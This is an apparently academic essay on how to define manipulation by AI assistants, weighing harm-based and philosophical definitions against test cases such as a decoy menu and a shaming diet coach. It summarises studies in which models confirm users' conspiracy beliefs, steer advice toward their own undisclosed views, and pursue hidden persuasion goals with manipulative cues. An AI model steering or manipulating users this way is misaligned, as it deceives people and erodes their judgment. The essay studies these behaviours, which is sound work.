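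These rates are rough. When what is being counted occurs in one in a thousand conversations, even a low false-positive rate can produce enough false positives to outnumber the real cases, and agreement within one level doesn't rule that out. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the figures as precise.

In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, declared partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word. Users generally asked for this. Anthropic stresses that they weren't passively manipulated and that Claude mostly went along with users who were handing over their own judgment. The study is therefore little evidence of how often AI systems manipulate people, but it's useful here because it compares how a conversation may have affected users with what they thought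 of it.

The comparison uses a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average, and this was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Approval fell below average when someone's value judgments or actions had apparently been distorted, but stayed above average when someone had adopted a false belief and seemed to be acting on it.

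The drop in approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Some users sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". People who say they regret something tend to rate it badly. The drop doesn't show that users usually notice when they have acted against their values, and many who do notice may never return to say so. People who leave ratings may also be unusual, a rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

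User approval is a poor test of harm, because users rated the risky conversations favorably. Using their later judgment instead helps in some cases. If a user calls a drafted message "perfect", sends it and soon regrets it, the help counts as a benefit by their first judgment and a harm by their later one. But this doesn't work when a conversation has led a user to believe in a conspiracy, because they will judge the conversation by the belief it gave them. The more completely an assistant changes someone's mind, the more favorably that person is likely to judge it later.

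Disapproval isn't a reliable sign of harm either. In the coach case, the user feels bad when the assistant tells them to be ashamed, and would probably give the message a thumbs down. Months later, in better health, they might approve of it. An observer would struggle to tell whether they had come to see the sense in it or had just got used to being spoken to that way.

The same weakness can carry over into training. Companies often train an assistant with a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select among them. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting replies this way didn't change the share of disempowering ones much, which is less alarming than the users' ratings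 but offers no real protection.

### Steering when nobody can show a loss

Sometimes no standard of welfare clearly favours either option. In *Advising or Convincing?*, a November 2026 study by Amazon researchers, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues tested how six language models handle such questions. They used 220 questions without an agreed answer: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. One is whether it's acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay.

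For each question, the researchers first made the model choose between two opposing positions six times to find out which side it took. Then, in new conversations, they asked it for three kinds of help. In the first, it had to argue for a given side. In the second, a user said someone had asked them the question, said which way they leaned, and wanted help thinking it through. In the third, the user had to make the decision themselves. The researchers ran every version with the user leaning each way.

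Two other models scored the replies from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that supported the tested model's own side. Let $s_1$ be the score when the user leans toward the model's side and $s_2$ the score when the user leans against it. The study then calculates

$$m=\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d=\frac{s_1-s_2}{2}$$

*m* measures how far the advice favours the model's side whatever the user thinks, and *d* measures how far it follows the user. In one example, about whether a small team should keep its code in a single repository or several, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured a single one. Its reply scored 2.0 for a user who agreed and 2.5 for a user who disagreed, so *m* is 2.25 and *d* is −0.25 for this pair. Both replies pushed the user toward the single repository, and both opened by offering to "pressure-test" the user's view.

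When asked for an argument, all six models argued either side almost perfectly, with an average *d* of 3.87 and an *m* near zero. They behaved very differently when a user wanted help thinking through a policy question. Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, with a *d* of 3.04 and an *m* of 0.30. Grok 4.6 gave its own side about as much weight as the user's, with an *m* of 1.52 and a *d* of 1.41. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in nearly nine out of ten replies. All six pushed their own side much harder on moral dilemmas than on policy.

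The models seldom disclosed that they were taking a side. When the user leaned against the model's view, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the model agreed with the user. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never mentioned having a view. Disclosure also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies, and Muse Glimmer 30B in none.

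The models may have criticised some positions more because the arguments against them were better, so the researchers tested whether the models' own views affected their advice. In the three models whose weights are public, they found the direction in internal activity that separates agreeing with a request from disagreeing, and shifted the activity along it, against the model's own view. Qwen3.8-27B's average score when helping a user think a question through went from +1.29 to −1.76. The same shift barely changed its replies when the task was to argue for a given side. About half of Ministral's replies were garbled at full strength, but a weaker shift left nearly all of them fluent and changed them in the same direction. The shift reversed the advice of these two models but barely changed Muse's on the moral questions, so there is fairly good evidence that a model's own view biases its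 advice in two of the three.

It is less clear whether the tilt is manipulation. A critical reply may give the user good reasons, and the study had no users, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But it describes a kind of influence that a harm condition hardly covers. If a team ends up with one repository instead of several, experienced engineers would disagree about whether it lost anything. One option may suit that team better, but a regulator would have no harm to point to.

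Some of the 220 questions aren't neutral in this way. One is whether an executive should secretly use a competitor's confidential information, and an assistant that steers the executive away from doing so probably benefits everyone except the executive.

Pradhan and colleagues are more worried about effects across many users. People who keep consulting the same assistant may drift toward its opinions, question by question, and come to disagree less with one another. That could be a serious loss to a society even if no individual is worse off. A harm condition limited to effects on the target would exclude this loss.

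### Counting subverted reasoning as a harm

A harm condition could also cover these cases if steering that bypasses users' reasoning counts as harming them. Akbulut and colleagues, in their Google DeepMind study, call this process harm and attribute it to all manipulation, even attempts that fail. On their account, outcome harm follows only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting change goes against the person's interests.

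The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About a third of the participants only read information cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option. In one condition, the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

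In the health studies, participants compared two fictitious supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning. The other took at least an hour and had few side effects. The researchers assigned one of the two supplements as the goal, and the cards or the model favoured it. Participants then rated their preference again, and could ask to consult a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial. These are the shares who did each thing, worked out from the study's counts:

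| Result in the health studies | Information cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened a preference for the promoted supplement | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked to consult an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The first row covers people who started out neutral or already favoured the promoted supplement, and the second covers people who favoured the other one. People were more likely to switch with Gemini than with the cards when Gemini was told to use manipulative cues. Without that instruction, Gemini was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Neither version of Gemini made a significant difference to what people did with their bonus or whether they asked for an adviser.

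Gemini was much more effective in finance. Among people who already favoured the promoted fund or were neutral, 17% strengthened their preference after reading the cards, compared with 42% and 49% after talking to the two versions of the model. Part of the contrast may come from the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, which Akbulut and colleagues think may reflect its built-in safeguards on medical topics.

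In the health task, neither supplement was clearly worse than the other, so the task was close to the equal-options case. Someone who switched from the slow sleep tablet to the fast one accepted some grogginess in exchange for falling asleep sooner, which many people would do unprompted. The study's proxy for outcome harm therefore shows that Gemini could change people's preferences, but not that the change left anyone worse off. The researchers chose this approach partly for ethical reasons and partly to detect effects well short of the "significant harm" in the EU AI Act.

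To measure process harm, the researchers used another language model to check the public policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the researchers had asked it to use them, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive on policy. Among participants who were neutral or already on the promoted side, 56% and 55% strengthened their view after talking to the two versions, compared with 47% of those who read the cards.

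Individual cues weren't consistently associated with success either. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those that maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information tended to produce more. These correlations are exploratory, and participants who felt frightened or guilty may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. Still, the correlations are evidence against using the number of cues as a proxy for harmful outcomes.

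The list of cues also covers only some of the test cases. The coach's "You should be ashamed of yourself" is a clear appeal to guilt, so it counts, even though the user gets healthier. The decoy in the meal case matches none of the eight cues, although the study's definition of manipulation includes exploiting people's biases. An assistant could therefore put decoys in every menu and still score zero for process harm.

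Treating attempts as harms is also odd. If the user reads the coach's message, laughs and orders the burger anyway, the assistant has tried to subvert their reasoning and failed. It makes sense for a company to record that attempt before releasing a model, because it may work on another user. But it would be more natural to say that the assistant did something objectionable without harming this user.

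### Too narrow or too broad

If only outcome harm counts, a harm condition therefore excludes all three test cases from the definition of manipulation, however badly the assistant treated the user's reasoning. Counting process harm as well would make the condition redundant, because it would then exclude nothing.

The broad version can also mislead. A reader who learns that a model became more prone to "harmful manipulation" will probably picture people losing money or taking the wrong medicine, when the model may only have appealed to guilt more often during the test.

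The best reply is that autonomy is part of welfare. On this view, running one's own life is part of what makes it go well, so when someone else steers a person's choices, that person loses something even if they end up healthier. This use of the word "harm" is more than convenient, because many adults would turn down a guardian who made slightly better decisions than they do, and they wouldn't feel they were giving up welfare for a principle.

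The loss of autonomy also comes in degrees. A default that the user can change with one tap takes away very little, while a coach that shames someone several times a day for a year may take away a good deal. Anthropic makes a similar point about disempowerment, which it says "is not binary". Asking Claude whether to send a message now is different from leaving every decision to it. A harm condition that required more than a trivial loss of autonomy would exclude the default and might include the coach, so it would no longer be redundant.

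This answers the charge of redundancy, but it handles welfare-neutral manipulation better than benevolent manipulation. Suppose a default and a decoy together reduce a user's welfare by 1 point through lost autonomy. In the equal-options case, the user gains nothing in return, so the steering counts as harmful. In the meal case, the same technique might also add 3 points through a better dinner. The user is then 2 points better off overall, so a condition based on overall welfare still wouldn't classify the steering as harmful. To cover the meal case, the condition would have to count the loss of autonomy separately, without offsetting it against the better dinner.

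Someone would also have to measure the loss, and the available scales weren't built for this. Sharma and colleagues rate how far users hand over their judgment and how readily Claude accepts it, so a user who never notices a decoy would probably be rated "none". The DeepMind study counts cues, which measures how often a model uses them but not how deeply they affect anyone. Its automated judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones, as judged by human raters. Rough measurement isn't a decisive objection, since a law that refers to "significant harm" also leaves a lot to judgment. But setting any threshold would require an account of what it means to subvert someone's reasoning, and philosophers disagree about that.

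## How philosophical definitions classify benevolent influence

Most philosophers define manipulation by how the influence works or what the influencer is trying to do, not by whether the target ends up worse off. Under these definitions, the assistant in the meal case can count as manipulative even though the dinner is healthier. Whether it does depends on the definition, because philosophers disagree about what a manipulator does to a person's reasoning. Under some definitions, the decoy or the coach doesn't count as manipulation, for reasons unrelated to welfare.

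### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, explains that they count influence as hidden when the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. Under this definition, if the target sees through the influence, the influencer has only attempted manipulation.

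One of Susser and colleagues' examples of manipulation is benevolent, and Dunstan (2023) retells it in *Manipulation and Influence*. Teddy plans to spend the evening online with a bottle of whisky. His friends know he reads everything on social media, so they post articles about the dangers of binge drinking. Teddy reads them and stops drinking for the night. Susser and colleagues say the friends manipulated him because they secretly inserted themselves into his decision.

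Dunstan disagrees, because the friends meant what they posted and Teddy thought it over. He compares the case to a handwashing sign that a hygiene-obsessed colleague has secretly put up in an office toilet for one offender. The offender might be annoyed to find out, but the sign is the same reminder whoever put it there. Dunstan seems right about the sign, which suggests that secrecy alone doesn't make influence manipulative.

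Applying the definition to the meal case requires knowing what has to be hidden. Klenk lists three candidates: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, and how the influence was generated. The user can see which dish the assistant has preselected and could guess that the assistant favours it, but few users would work out why the inferior dish is on the list. The default is therefore fairly open and the decoy is probably hidden, although a user who had taken a marketing course might spot the decoy and so not be manipulated. The definition gives the same result in the equal-options case. If there were a secret commission, the assistant's aim would be hidden as well as its method.

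By this definition, the coach doesn't manipulate anyone. That is a problem for the definition, because open guilt trips are familiar examples of manipulation. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* gives the example of Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father thinks she should save the money, but he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels. Barnhill points out that Janice may know exactly what her father is doing, and how, even as she gives in.

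Some philosophers reply that only the intention has to be hidden. Gregory Whitfield sets a weaker condition, that the manipulator could plausibly deny the intention. Neither version accounts well for teenagers who press a friend to smoke, since everyone involved knows what the teenagers want.

There is one theoretical reason to require that manipulation be hidden, which Klenk presents as a dilemma. If the target knows about the influence and goes along with it willingly, it's hard to say what is wrong. If they know about it and go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Requiring manipulation to be hidden distinguishes it from both. But the coach case is a problem here, as it was for Carroll and colleagues' rule, because a user who resents the remark and gives in to it was still free to ignore it.

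Klenk also objects on moral grounds. If exposing an influence stops it from being manipulation, the obvious remedy is to train people to notice it. That puts the burden on the targets, when regulators could instead deal with whoever is influencing them.

### Two readings of "bypassing reason"

Joseph Raz says that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups this view with the popular idea that manipulation bypasses reason, and shows that neither obvious reading of "bypasses reason" works.

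Taken literally, "bypassing reason" means producing behaviour with no input from deliberation. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as well as people imagine, and so would hypnosis. But flattery, nagging and guilt trips give the target something to think about, so hardly any everyday manipulation would qualify. The coach's user thinks about the remark, and the decoy works through a comparison the user makes. The default comes closest, since someone who taps "order" without looking at the alternatives has barely deliberated, but even that user has decided to order dinner.

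On a looser reading, any non-rational influence bypasses reason. All three test cases then count as manipulation, but so do many things that nobody objects to, such as dressing up for a job interview. The candidate wants to make an impression, and one smart outfit is little evidence of what they will be like at work. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, notes that we would normally call this "dressing appropriately", and that wearing whatever one felt like would be silly and perhaps disrespectful.

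Graphic warnings on cigarette packets raise the same problem. Most smokers already know that smoking can kill them, so a photograph of a diseased lung adds fear but little information. Sunstein's *Manipulation* includes such warnings in a list of cases for readers to classify, along with a father who urges his adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising them and hinting that he may not live much longer. Many readers would probably call the father manipulative but hesitate to say the same of the warnings, although both appeal to emotion.

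Cohen extends the point to tone of voice. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer, depending on the tone. Tone isn't an argument, so if everything other than argument bypasses reason, all speech is manipulative. Cohen (2025) argues in another chapter, *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, that rational persuasion and other influence are often two aspects of the same thing.

The natural repair is to accept that some appeals to emotion engage reason. Fear is a sensible response to the risk of lung cancer, so a picture that frightens smokers may help them think. But we then have to say which emotional appeals engage reason, and that is close to the question the phrase was supposed to answer. Raz's word "perverts" is better than "bypasses", since dressing up for an interview doesn't seem to pervert the interviewer's decision, but he would also have to explain what perverting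 a decision involves.

Many writers say that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. Cohen thinks this crude formula covers a surprising range of cases, including decoys, where a manipulator makes an item look better by showing it next to an inferior one. The meal and equal-options cases would therefore both count as manipulation. But the philosopher Moti Gorin describes a case in which nothing goes wrong with the target's reasoning. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, gives him the best arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques considers them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. If James has manipulated him, as Gorin and Cohen think, a manipulator can use good arguments and leave the target's reasoning intact.

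### Faulty mental states

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Noggle defines manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions "fall short of these ideals", or fall further short than they already do.

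This definition deals well with the examples that cause trouble for "bypassing reason", because it depends on where the influencer tries to move the levers, not on the technique. Noggle gives the example of someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, and calls this "non-rational counselling". Dunstan says the same of the cigarette warnings, which remind smokers of risks they know about but seldom think of. Cohen, who ultimately rejects Noggle's definition, calls it perhaps the most compelling in the literature.

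In Noggle's definition, the ideals are those the influencer thinks apply to the target. Noggle gives two reasons for this. First, it makes manipulation like lying, which depends on what the speaker believes rather than on what is true. Second, people can obey a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it, and they know their own intentions better than they know which emotion is really appropriate.

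As a result, a transcript can't show whether the coach's remark is manipulative. If the designers sincerely think that people who break their diets should be ashamed, it isn't, however unkind it is. If they think a little regret would be enough, and chose shame because it worked better in tests, the remark is manipulative. In Barnhill's second story, Janice has embezzled money, and her father spends the weekend telling her that this was wrong and that she should return it. She feels guilty and gives the money back. Barnhill doesn't count this as manipulation, because the father thinks the guilt is deserved. Ordering the wrong dinner is much more like booking a holiday than like embezzlement, so most designers would probably have to admit that the coach's shaming is excessive.

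In the meal case, every statement on the screen is true, but that doesn't rule out manipulation. Noggle counts even accurate red herrings as manipulation because they direct attention to something irrelevant, and a dish that nobody is meant to order seems to be a red herring. The designers could reply that the user was already biased toward the burger and that the decoy brings their view of the two dishes closer to the truth. If the designers believe this, it's unclear whether they are leading the user astray. They can't give this reply in the equal-options case, where an accurate user would see the dishes as equally good and the decoy makes one look better. The equal-options case is therefore a clearer example of manipulation than the meal case, even though nobody gains or loses in it and the user benefits in the meal case.

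Because Noggle's definition relies on the influencer's own view, he accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears doesn't manipulate anyone, and says we should criticise the racism instead. Some philosophers avoid this result by using objective ideals, but they then have to say how much shame a takeaway really deserves. Nagging and peer pressure pose a separate problem because they can work without giving the target any faulty belief or emotion. Noggle later extended his definition to cover people who give in to pressure against their own better judgment.

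For AI systems, the requirement of intent may be the biggest problem. Klenk describes website software that automatically tests several designs and keeps the one that sells most. That design may use tricks that nobody chose or noticed. A health assistant trained to keep people on their diets could learn to shame them in much the same way. Unless the system has intentions, or its designers knew and approved, nobody has tried to make the user fall short of any ideal, so Noggle's definition does not count the shaming as manipulation.

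### Influence that doesn't track reasons

Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". In the full definition, which Cohen examines in detail, one person manipulates another into doing something by influencing them deliberately and without coercion, when one of these conditions holds:

1. The influencer believes that the other person lacks sufficient reason to do it.
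2. The influencer believes that the person has sufficient reason, but isn't motivated by it.
3. The influencer is motivated by that reason, but deliberately gets the person to act on a different one.
4. The influencer uses a means that doesn't reliably track reasons.

The fourth condition covers the meal and equal-options cases even without the decoy, because Gorin's examples of the means it describes include powerful defaults. The coach probably meets the third condition, because its designers want the user to be healthier but get them back on the diet by making them want to stop feeling ashamed. The equal-options case also meets the second condition if a restaurant pays for the steering.

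Cohen objects that the fourth condition covers far too much. Someone who pats a discouraged colleague on the shoulder uses a means that doesn't track reasons, but nobody would call it manipulation. Cohen also thinks the definition misses some cases, and his example is benevolent. Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice for her own good. He plans to follow the same advice himself, but he knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he speaks in a flat voice to keep her from guessing his plan. Cohen considers this manipulative although Michael has no ulterior motive. The counterexample may be weaker than Cohen thinks, because a deliberately flat voice doesn't track reasons either and could meet the fourth condition.

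A different pair of examples is harder for Gorin to answer. Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she would meet useful people there, but he is hoping she might bring a friend he likes. Cohen sees no manipulation in this. He thinks it would be manipulative if David had approached Dina with the same advice, knowing she was attracted to him. Gorin's conditions don't mention who started the conversation, so they don't account for this difference. It could also matter for a shopping assistant that earns commissions, which might give a good recommendation when a user asks or send the same one unprompted.

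Jason Hanna's definition is less demanding than Gorin's fourth condition. He suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". The pat on the shoulder no longer counts as manipulation unless it clouds the colleague's thinking. The case of Jacques is a problem for Hanna's definition, though, because James used only arguments.

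"For the worse" also needs a baseline. If a user choosing from a plain menu would already have been biased toward the burger, the decoy may just replace one distortion with another. In the equal-options case, a user who would have judged the two dishes equally good now thinks one is better, which is a small but fairly clear loss of accuracy. The coach could worsen or improve the user's deliberation, because shame can stop people thinking about anything else or remind them of a goal they had forgotten.

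Massimo Renzo's definition seems to fit benevolent manipulation well. He says a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so as to make them fall short. A person can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. In the meal case, the user has good reason to order the healthier dish but orders it because it looks impressive next to a worse one. The coach's user has good reason to return to the diet but does so to escape the shame. In the equal-options case, the user has enough reason to order either dish, and the decoy gives them a bad reason to prefer one.

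The main worry in the encyclopedia about definitions of this kind is that reasons come in several sorts, including moral, prudential, objective and subjective, and it matters which sort the manipulator interferes with. For example, the coach's user asked for help and then ignored the diet, which might be a reason to feel some shame. If so, a user who responds to that reason isn't falling short. The definition might also count a lot of ordinary encouragement as manipulation, such as praising a friend's new shoes to get them to go running when they have a heart condition. Renzo could reply that the praise doesn't interfere with the friend's efforts to respond to the better reason for running, which is their health.

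Under Klenk's definition, an influence is manipulative if the influencer aims at some effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the target doesn't explain the choice of means. The influencer need not intend to lead anyone astray. For software, we can replace the aim with a function. The default and the decoy function to change what people order, so the meal and equal-options cases both count as manipulation, whoever benefits. For the coach, Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. An assistant with that aim might have told the user how many of the week's meals had been off the diet. The difference between that and "You should be ashamed of yourself" is evidence of manipulation.

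Klenk's definition handles automated systems better than Noggle's, but it has trouble with the job interview. An applicant chooses a suit because it makes a good impression, and may not care whether it reveals a reason to hire them. Since Klenk doesn't count this as manipulation, he would have to show that the suit does reveal a reason, perhaps that the applicant takes the job seriously. He also admits that his definition might classify every generative AI system as manipulative, in which case it wouldn't help designers decide which messages to remove.

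### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Some philosophers do include a condition about the target's interests. Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's definition but adds that the target must fall short of the ideals in ways "typically not in her self-interest", or in ways that will probably work against her interests in the particular situation.

The first is a fictional scene in which Karl Rove persuades George W. Bush that decisions that look tough, such as invading Iraq, will get him re-elected. Invading a country to win an election is so selfish that it falls far short of any ideal, and Barnhill stipulates that Rove knows this. Noggle's definition would count Rove's advice as manipulation, but to Barnhill it looks like ordinary political advice. She suspects this has something to do with the advice serving Bush's own interests.

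The simplest change would be to require that the target act against their own best interests. Barnhill rejects this requirement, using the example of a hospital patient who won't take his heart medicine. A nurse flirtatiously asks whether he is going to make her beg, and he smiles and takes it. The medicine is good for him, but Barnhill still thinks the nurse manipulated him.

Next, Barnhill tries exempting any influence that makes people more self-interested. She imagines Rove spurring Bush on by mentioning that his opponent went to Princeton, whose graduates Bush can't stand. She thinks Rove is manipulating Bush if Bush's malice is hot and barely controlled, but not if it's cold and under control, because people in the hot state tend to act against their own interests. This is why she writes "typically". She adds the words about the particular situation because of a last variation, in which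 Rove is secretly working for the opponent and provokes the malice so that voters will see it.

The clause therefore concerns the kind of lapse, not the outcome, and it is easy to misread. *Interpersonal Manipulation* reports Barnhill as holding that manipulation must hurt the target's self-interest. Dunstan also treats the clause as a requirement that the influence go against the target's interests. His counterexample is persuading a friend who loves conspiracy theories to quit smoking by telling him that nicotine makes people susceptible to government mind control. The friend becomes healthier but gains a false belief. This is a good objection to requiring actual harm, but Barnhill can reply that believing nonsense is typically bad for people. Her draft also excludes simple lies from manipulation, so she might not count the case as manipulation anyway.

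Dunstan has a better argument about the Princeton example. An adviser may think that college rivalry is childish but appropriate for this president, in which case the adviser isn't manipulating him under Noggle's definition, and no extra clause is needed. But this argument doesn't apply to the scenes in Barnhill's draft, where Rove recognises the ideals that Bush is falling short of.

With the word "typically", the definition classifies the nurse's case correctly only if we describe the lapse broadly. Letting a flirtatious remark settle a medical question is usually bad for you, but letting a nurse's flirtatious remark persuade you to take prescribed medicine is usually good for you. The coach case has the same ambiguity. Giving in to excessive shame typically hurts people, but giving in to it when an assistant is holding you to a diet you chose may typically help. In the meal case, the lapse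 could be described as being swayed by a decoy or, more narrowly, as being swayed by a decoy that promotes healthy food.

Barnhill's draft contains a possible answer. She suggests that manipulators exploit weaknesses, meaning traits such as gullibility or vanity that tend to make people fall short in ways that are bad for them. If the clause is about traits, the broad descriptions are the right ones. A tendency to feel too much guilt is a weakness even when it gets someone back on a diet. All three test cases could then be manipulation, provided that the influencer makes the user fall short of an ideal in the first place.

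But what is typical can change. If health assistants became so common that most decoys people met steered them toward better food, being swayed by decoys would typically be in their interest. The meal case would then stop being manipulation under the first half of the clause, although nothing on the user's screen had changed. The equal-options case depends on the first half alone, because the user has nothing to lose in the present context.

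Barnhill's clause is the closest these definitions come to a harm condition, but it gives little support to requiring a harmful outcome. She considered such a requirement and dropped it because of a case in which a patient benefited.

### Manipulation as a cluster of features

Definitions of manipulation face so many counterexamples that some philosophers doubt it can be defined. Felicia Ackerman argues that manipulation is connected with many features, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Barnhill finds this view tempting, and jokes that she will fall back on it if her own account meets too many counterexamples.

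Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, develops the idea by treating manipulation as a cluster concept, which has a set of criteria but none that every case must meet. The encyclopedia lists these features: the influencer intends to operate the target like a mechanism, gets into the target's head, and exploits psychological vulnerabilities; the influence is not transparent, has unwanted effects on the target, and differs from what people would expect in the situation. Many of these features come in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence.

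Bad effects on the target can therefore make a case more manipulative, but their absence doesn't rule out manipulation. "Unwanted" also differs from "harmful". In the meal case, a user who dislikes salad has had an unwanted dinner, however healthy it was. The coach's user wanted to keep to the diet but presumably didn't want to feel ashamed.

The decoy is not transparent, exploits a bias and is probably not what users expect from an ordering assistant, so the meal and equal-options cases are fairly close to typical manipulation. The coach exploits shame and causes an unwanted feeling, but it does so openly, and whether users would expect this depends on what they thought they were signing up for. Cohen's account explains well why people would disagree about the coach. It is less useful for reaching a yes-or-no answer, because it doesn't specify how much each feature counts.

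### The verdicts compared

"Yes" in the table means that the case counts as manipulation. The last row is a condition that requires outcome harm, for comparison.

| Definition | Meal case | Coach case | Equal-options case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Probably | No | Probably |
| Bypassing reason, read literally | No | No | No |
| Non-rational influence (Raz, read broadly) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
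| Trickery into faulty mental states (Noggle) | Depends | Depends | Probably |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Worsened deliberation (Hanna) | Depends | Depends | Probably |
| Interference with responding to reasons (Renzo) | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Lapses typically or likely against self-interest (Barnhill) | Depends | Depends | Depends |
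| Cluster of features (Cohen) | Leans yes | Borderline | Leans yes |
| Outcome harm required | No | No | No |

Several of the uncertain verdicts depend on what the designers believed. Noggle and Barnhill would want to know whether the designers thought the shame was deserved, and whether they saw the decoy as a correction to the user's bias or just as a way to sell salads. Hanna's verdict on the meal case depends on how well the user would have compared the dishes on a plain menu. For the coach, Klenk would need to know why the assistant produced that sentence, which might mean looking at how the company trained it. Susser and colleagues would need to know how easily the user could have noticed the decoy's effect.

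The commission in the equal-options case makes little difference. It would give Gorin a second ground for calling the steering manipulative, and it would add a hidden aim to a method that is probably hidden already. But the default meets Gorin's fourth condition even without the commission, and for Klenk it is enough that the assistant's designers chose the decoy to change orders.

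## Exploiting biases to steer people toward healthier choices

Several of these verdicts depend on how the technique affects the user's thinking. A default may lead someone to order a dish without thinking at all, while a decoy may lead them to think hard about a comparison that the assistant has rigged. Because defaults, framing, salience and decoys differ in this way, the usual defences of nudging suit some of them better than others.

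### Where each technique enters a decision

A default takes effect when people do nothing, so an employee who never opens the pension form joins the plan without deciding to. Defaults also influence people who do think about the choice. According to Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, a default leads consumers to focus disproportionately on the reasons for choosing it. A user who considers a preselected dish may therefore think mostly about its merits. In seven experiments, Steffel and colleagues found that disclosing a default's purpose changed how fair people thought the default was but didn't weaken its effect, because people didn't know how to correct for it.

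Framing acts earlier, before the patient starts to deliberate. A surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate states the same fact as one who quotes a 10% fatality rate, but the first may lead a patient to picture recovering and the second to picture dying. Either patient may then deliberate for a week, starting from that picture. Converting the survival rate to a fatality rate, or the reverse, might remove much of the effect, but nothing in the conversation prompts the patient to do it.

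Food at eye level is salient, so cafeteria customers see it first. Someone in a hurry may take it without looking further, while someone with more time will compare it with the rest. Facts can be salient too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nutrition labels, which only add information, might lead people to choose food for health rather than taste.

A decoy works only if the person makes a comparison. Suppose a user is torn between a $12 grain bowl and a less healthy $9 burger. The assistant adds a smaller bowl at $13. The original bowl is clearly better than the smaller one, which costs more. The burger is not clearly better than the smaller bowl, since it is cheaper but less healthy. A user who notices this has compared the dishes correctly, but the smaller bowl has no bearing on whether a healthier dinner is worth $3 more.

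*Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that the standard explanation of nudges, that they affect automatic thinking but not deliberation, has done badly in tests. People's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, but doesn't seem to depend on whether they decide automatically or deliberately. The Psychonomic Society's *You should read this article* describes a similar proposal, that a shop's healthy-food display can work well if customers agree that the food is healthy and care about eating healthy food. If this is right, the default in the meal case mostly moves people who already had some inclination toward the healthier dish. That is reassuring about what they end up choosing, but someone with a slight preference for that dish can still choose it because of a rigged comparison.

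### Some arrangement is unavoidable

The defence that some arrangement is unavoidable applies to the surgeon as well as the cafeteria manager, since a surgeon who gives both figures still has to say one first. Noggle's subway story counters this defence, because Jones could have avoided shoving his rival even though he couldn't avoid bumping people. Similarly, a cafeteria has to put something on the eye-level shelf, but the manager doesn't have to choose it based on what customers will buy. The manager could rotate the dishes, or put the heaviest trays where they are easiest to lift.

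The comparison is unfair to the manager in one respect, because Jones makes his rival miss an interview, whereas the customer gets a decent lunch. A manager who rotates the dishes, knowing that eye-level food sells better, lets some people eat worse. That may be a good reason to put the salad at eye level, but it rests on the benefit to customers and would apply equally if the arrangement were avoidable.

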